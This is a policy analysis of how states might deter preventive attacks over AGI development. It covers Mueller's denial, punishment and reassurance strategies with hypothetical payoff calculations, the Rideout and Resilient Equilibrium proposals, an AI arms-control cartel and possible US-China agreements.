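A government that fears its rival's AGI still has to decide that attacking is better than waiting, and the rival can influence that decision. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do so. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation that would outweigh the gains from attacking, or offer reassurance and rewards so that the other side sees less need to attack. Deterrence theorists call these denial, punishment and positive inducements. Mueller writes mainly about the United States and China deterring each other, but he thinks most of his points also apply to other attackers, and even to AI companies that might attack their competitors.

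Each of the three strategies changes a different term in the earlier calculation, in which a leader attacks if p × q × L > C. Protection lowers q, the chance that an attack works. The threat of retaliation raises C, the expected loss from attacking, and reassurance lowers L, the loss from being dominated. The table starts from the same values (q = 0.5, L = 100, C = 22) and shows the level that p, the leader's estimate of the chance of being dominated, must exceed for the leader to attack.

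| Strategy | Assumed effect | The leader attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.44 |
| Protection | q falls to 0.2 | Never attacks |
| Threat of retaliation | C rises to 42 | 0.84 |
| Reassurance | L falls to 50 | 0.88 |

The figures are hypothetical and don't indicate which strategy is easiest to carry out, but they show that a state can prevent an attack without convincing its rival that AGI is far away.

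### Making an attack fail

To protect its AI industry, a state can intercept attacks, hide or disguise the targets, harden them, and keep spares, which could include computing capacity in allied countries. Protecting data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from assassination or bribery requires different measures for each. Mueller also recommends avoiding any single point whose loss would stop everything. For example, a hardened data centre would still stop working if an attacker cut its only power supply.

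These measures work whatever the rival does, so the state doesn't have to carry out a threat or keep a promise. It does have to spend money in advance and accept slower research. The more valuable a company thinks it would be to reach AGI first, the more it will resent the delay. Mueller expects resistance in the United States from firms that see no need for the sacrifice, because private companies own most of the industry there and the government has limited influence over them. Partial protection may also be of little use, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. He therefore wants experts to play the attacker and look for weaknesses that are not obvious.

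Protecting the leading country's AI industry leaves a rival with no useful way to attack it, though the rival may be as frightened as before. The rival might then look for another way to hurt the leading country, such as attacking Taiwan's chip factories. Protection against hackers and conventional missiles also would not counter a nuclear ultimatum, since few data centres could survive a nuclear strike.

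Mueller calls this strategy "protect and preempt" because a state could also destroy its rival's means of attack before the rival used them, at the risk of starting a major war.

### Making an attack costly, and the problem of covert attacks

Threatening retaliation can be cheaper than protecting everything. The United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China, and weaker states have often relied on threats when they could not defend themselves. But a country that attacks an AI project with hackers, secret agents or missiles risks few soldiers, so the defender cannot count on inflicting heavy battlefield losses and has to threaten the attacking country itself.

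The rival also has to believe the threat. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or place AI facilities near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. They can announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, though this also tells an opponent how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. In a footnote, he mentions automatic retaliation as an extreme solution, as in the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imagined doomsday machine. This would remove any doubt about whether a leader would follow through, but the leader would be unable to stop a response to a false alarm.

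A covert attack weakens all these threats because the attacker may expect to escape punishment. In the earlier example, sabotage had a 10 percent chance of success and cost 2. Suppose that the victim now threatens retaliation that would cost the attacker 40. Sabotage is then worthwhile if

0.1 × p × 100 > 2 + (chance of being identified × 40)

If the victim would certainly identify the attacker, the right side is 42 and sabotage is never worthwhile. If the chance of identification is 10 percent, the right side is 6 and sabotage is worthwhile when p is above 0.6. A stronger threat would help a little, but raising the chance of identification to 25 percent would deter the attack completely, because the right side would be 12 and the left side cannot exceed 10.

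Mueller therefore regards the ability to trace attacks as plainly desirable. But it deters only attackers who believe they would be traced, so a state that keeps its tracing methods secret may deter nobody. Demonstrating this ability would strengthen deterrence but could help the next attacker avoid detection.

The threat of retaliation, like protection, makes an attack less attractive without removing the fear that could prompt it. Mueller expects nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks, and they are also the most obvious answer to a nuclear ultimatum over AGI. But they offer little help when a training run is corrupted in a way that may have been an accident.

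### Making an attack unnecessary

A rival that expected to live well in a world with American AGI would have no reason to attack. Mueller says the United States should want other countries to welcome its leadership in AI, but admits that persuading Beijing is ambitious at present. He expects reassurance to work better with other countries, at least in the near term. He warns against planning as if today's hostility were permanent, since the United States and China will both change leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before anyone builds AGI.

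He suggests joint projects between American and Chinese companies, and openness that would make American intentions easier to judge. Even a group of allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if the allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. A more drastic option is to deliberately leave AI infrastructure exposed, as supporters of MAIM propose, so that a rival knows it could respond to bad behaviour.

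Promises may not be believed, and Mueller offers no complete solution to this. A country's reputation changes slowly, and suspicious foreigners can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms their suspicions. If its words and actions conflict, they will judge it by its actions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. A yearly share of computing power, for example, would give China something to lose each year, whereas it would have nothing to lose after a single large reward. But ongoing rewards only reduce the commitment problem, because the United States could stop them if AGI made it so strong that it no longer cared about China's reaction.

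Of the three strategies, only reassurance reduces the fear itself. It could also remove the motive for a nuclear threat, though Mueller proposes no reassurance specifically about nuclear weapons.

The strategies can interfere with each other. A state cannot be both as well protected as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also give the rival better tools for an attack. Forces that can retaliate can usually also strike first. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better tracing of cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring.

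### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller turned some of these ideas into AGI Rideout, a proposal for the United States. The country would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons before those weapons led to aggression. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI and leave later leaders as many choices as possible.

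The name comes from nuclear strategy. A force that can survive an attack does not have to respond as soon as someone launches a missile at it. Mueller, discussing the paper on a RAND podcast, compares the hoped-for change with the easing of Cold War fears once each superpower's weapons could survive a surprise attack. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, calls time "an asset" and says this survivability made the system more forgiving of mistakes because leaders no longer faced an all-or-nothing decision.

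If an American president heard that China was about to sabotage a leading AI laboratory, Rideout would give the president less reason to strike first. The president could wait to see whether the report was true if copies of the laboratory's models were safe elsewhere and other data centres could take over the work. China's leaders would also have less to gain from the sabotage, and if it happened, there would be less pressure to respond quickly.

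Frelinger and Mueller think the government has limited influence over the speed and direction of AI, so a plan that depended on controlling either could fail. They do not present Rideout as a way to win the race or to slow it. On the podcast, they compare the path to AGI to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where a crew's main task is to keep the boat upright. They are not committed to a particular definition of AGI and expect most of their advice to apply to any advanced AI with similar abilities.

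An anonymous blog review of the paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five assumptions behind a strategy of sprinting to AGI: that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, that the lead will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but a strategy that needs all of them is fragile. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time:

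0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

Rideout would still be useful if several of these assumptions failed, but according to the review it would probably not be cheap. Duplicated facilities and tighter security take money and engineers away from research. A government that was sure it would win and that nobody would attack would see this as waste.

The review also objects that Beijing might interpret hardened data centres as preparation for a confrontation or an attempt to monopolise AGI. Mueller's chapter partly answers this objection by arguing that most ways of protecting an AI industry, such as spare power supplies, add little offensive power. But protection can make its owner more likely to attack if it reduces what the owner would lose in the fighting that followed, a complaint strategists have long made about missile defences. Whether Beijing worried would probably depend on what else Washington was doing.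 Hardening combined with operations against Chinese laboratories would look much more threatening than hardening alone.

Another objection is that the United States would have to notice a rival developing a dangerous weapon in time to counter it, while critics of MAIM say that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. The review calls this a contradiction, but it is less serious than it sounds, because a weapon eventually has to leave the laboratory for tests and production, where spies and satellites can see more. A cyberweapon might give no such warning. A false alarm would also do less harm under Rideout than under MAIM, because it would lead to an unnecessary defence rather than a strike on another country.

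Rideout is modeled on nuclear history, but neither of its two main lines of work includes a response to nuclear threats over AGI. The strategy would help prevent nuclear war only indirectly, by reducing the number of conventional attacks and cyberattacks that could escalate.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr's essay on the path to superintelligence proposes a different mixture, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He describes it as a tentative idea with four elements.

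- *Restraint and reassurance.* The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make the promise part of its official doctrine, and show restraint in how it used new AI capabilities.
- *Intelligence and awareness.* The United States would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, trace attacks to those responsible, and watch for misuse and loss of control. Mazarr expects this information to become more important than reports on rival armed forces.
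- *Continued investment.* The country would keep up in both developing and applying AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.
- *Resilience.* It would protect its AI industry and prepare the rest of society for AI-related disasters, with stronger cybersecurity, public training and plans for running essential services when systems fail.

Mazarr regards resilience as the most important element. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes it as the central goal of AI policy in general. The paper defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and contrasts it with the wait-and-see approach governments have taken so far.

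The four elements affect several steps on the way to war. Investment reduces the fear of falling behind, and the mutual promise addresses the fear of being attacked. Better intelligence may prevent a government from mistaking ordinary progress for a breakthrough. Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but hopes they would provide a basis for further measures. A promise not to attack is easy to break, and its main value may be that a government preparing to break it would have to overcome objections from its own officials and allies.

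Mazarr wants resilience to deter attacks on AI as guaranteed retaliation deterred attacks between the nuclear powers during the Cold War. But a data centre that survives an attack can't strike back as a missile submarine can, so protecting AI deters only by denial, and the threat of punishment has to come from elsewhere. Mazarr seems to recognise this, since he also wants the country to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". He does not say whether these include nuclear weapons, and none of the four elements deals with a nuclear ultimatum.

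Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium have much in common, and both reject attacks on AI projects as a regular policy. They differ most in how much they depend on the other side. The United States could carry out Rideout's main measures alone, even if China refused to talk. It could also start Mazarr's plan alone, but the plan's promises need a partner. Mazarr explicitly includes keeping up in AI, while Frelinger and Mueller aim to avoid disaster whoever is ahead. He also wants society to be able to withstand terrorists and uncontrolled AI as well as foreign governments, whereas Rideout concentrates on conflict between states.

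The proposals also rely on different expectations about speed. Mazarr is confident that leaders will stay calm because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Frelinger and Mueller also expect uneven progress, and think the transition could last longer than many people imagine, but they offer their strategy for whatever course the technology takes. A sudden advance that convinced one side its last chance to act was near would do more damage to Resilient Equilibrium, because its promises would matter most at that point and be hardest to believe.

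### Why ordinary arms control may not work

A treaty could in principle limit the most frightening uses of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, outside scholars who wrote another of the commissioned chapters, doubt that governments could verify one. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces.

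Each feature makes the other a bigger obstacle to inspection. Inspectors would have to examine the software closely to know what it was for, because the uses look alike. Since AI is so widespread, that examination would also reveal business secrets and military weaknesses that had nothing to do with the treaty. Governments could accept nuclear inspections because a visit to a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for the general-purpose models on which other systems depend.

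RAND suggests making military AI easier to recognise. Governments have done this with other technologies, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so observers could tell them apart. AI tends to make military and civilian technology harder to distinguish. For example, a cargo ship that sails itself could become a warship without the crew quarters that once helped to identify one.

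Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set common standards for military systems. Members might add digital watermarks to military AI, run it on special hardware, or require it to explain its decisions in a form that people can check. Audits would confirm these features. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology and impose stricter conditions on others.

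In their view, no single dominant country could impose such rules, because too many others can build AI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out other governments and the companies that do most AI development. The companies might join for commercial reasons. Buyers pay more for wood certified as responsibly forested, for example, and American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments could also lower the cost of compliance, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

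A watermark identifies a system only if its owner wants to follow the rules, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the watermark out. Auditors would still have to distinguish military software from civilian programs. The cartel could make such cheating riskier, especially if its members had disclosed a lot before they were tempted to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Iran, which found its nuclear work harder to conceal because it had already accepted inspections.

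Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would work only if any secret lead were short and brought a limited advantage, and if compliance did not expose valuable company information. In particular, the first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel could therefore calm exaggerated fears about what a rival was building, interrupting the path to war early, but it would collapse if states had good reason to fear a decisive weapon. Vaynman and Volpe use nuclear agreements as examples to learn from and do not propose rules for nuclear threats over AI.

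### What the United States and China could agree on

RAND's Michael Chase and William Marcellino look for narrower agreements. They find that two of the five problems Mitre and Predd list give the United States and China more reason to cooperate than to compete: non-experts who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act on their own. Neither government wants a terrorist to release a new disease, and neither can manage the danger alone. Mutual restraint on wonder weapons would be "extremely difficult" because both countries are seeking the same decisive advantage.

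They recommend deliberate diplomacy that builds on existing but underdeveloped channels. Cooperation against terrorists could help in a crisis if officials on each side already knew whom to call and had some experience of checking what the other side told them, though it would not remove the fear of losing to a rival. Mueller also recommends talks on shared risks and on uses of AI that would benefit both countries, as a small way to make the status quo more acceptable.

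Chase and Marcellino's proposal has the clearest connection to nuclear weapons of any here, because it would build on the 2024 agreement to keep decisions about using them in human hands. They suggest extending this restraint to other AI-enabled systems that could cause accidental escalation. That would interrupt the last part of the path to war, when a limited clash escalates. It would not prevent a deliberate threat, because a president who personally ordered a nuclear ultimatum over a rival's AGI project would be complying with the 2024 agreement.

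The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and by early October it was too recent to judge its results. Chase and Marcellino's analysis suggests that terrorism and loss of control would be the easiest subjects to begin with, but the danger of preventive war calls for harder ones, such as whether either side would regard sabotage of an AI project as an act of war. Talks let officials discuss that question but do not bind either government to an answer.

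### When there is no time to adapt

The Cold War model behind Rideout depends on having time to adapt. The superpowers needed more than a decade to make their nuclear forces survivable, and they went through several frightening crises on the way. The RAND essay *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI* argues that states will not have that time with AGI. It suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to build, in advance, the parts of a security architecture that would give them the freedom of action they took for granted in the nuclear era. This makes the global security architecture that Predd and colleagues call for more urgent, since governments may not be able to build it by trial and error.

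Submarine planning shows how serious the mismatch could be. OpenAI asks its readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. This is a supposition, not a forecast. Faster research could also improve decoys and other ways of hiding, but a navy cannot replace its submarines every few years.

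Such a jump would threaten the basis of Rideout as well as its schedule. If AI made hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, leaders could again feel they had to act quickly, no matter how many spare data centres they had built.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a related economic problem. If AI improved itself fast enough, a country that survived every attack might still fall too far behind to catch up, so surviving the transition would only delay its defeat. Rideout's work on countermeasures and the continued investment Mazarr proposes both address this danger, but only for a country that stays close to the leader. They offer little to a state already far behind, which has the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

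Because AI could advance rapidly, there is reason to start early on measures that are useful in any case. A company can store protected copies of its models in several places within months, and two governments could agree on an emergency contact about as quickly. New power supplies, dispersed data centres and more survivable nuclear forces take years, so a government that waits for proof of a rapid advance will not have them in time.
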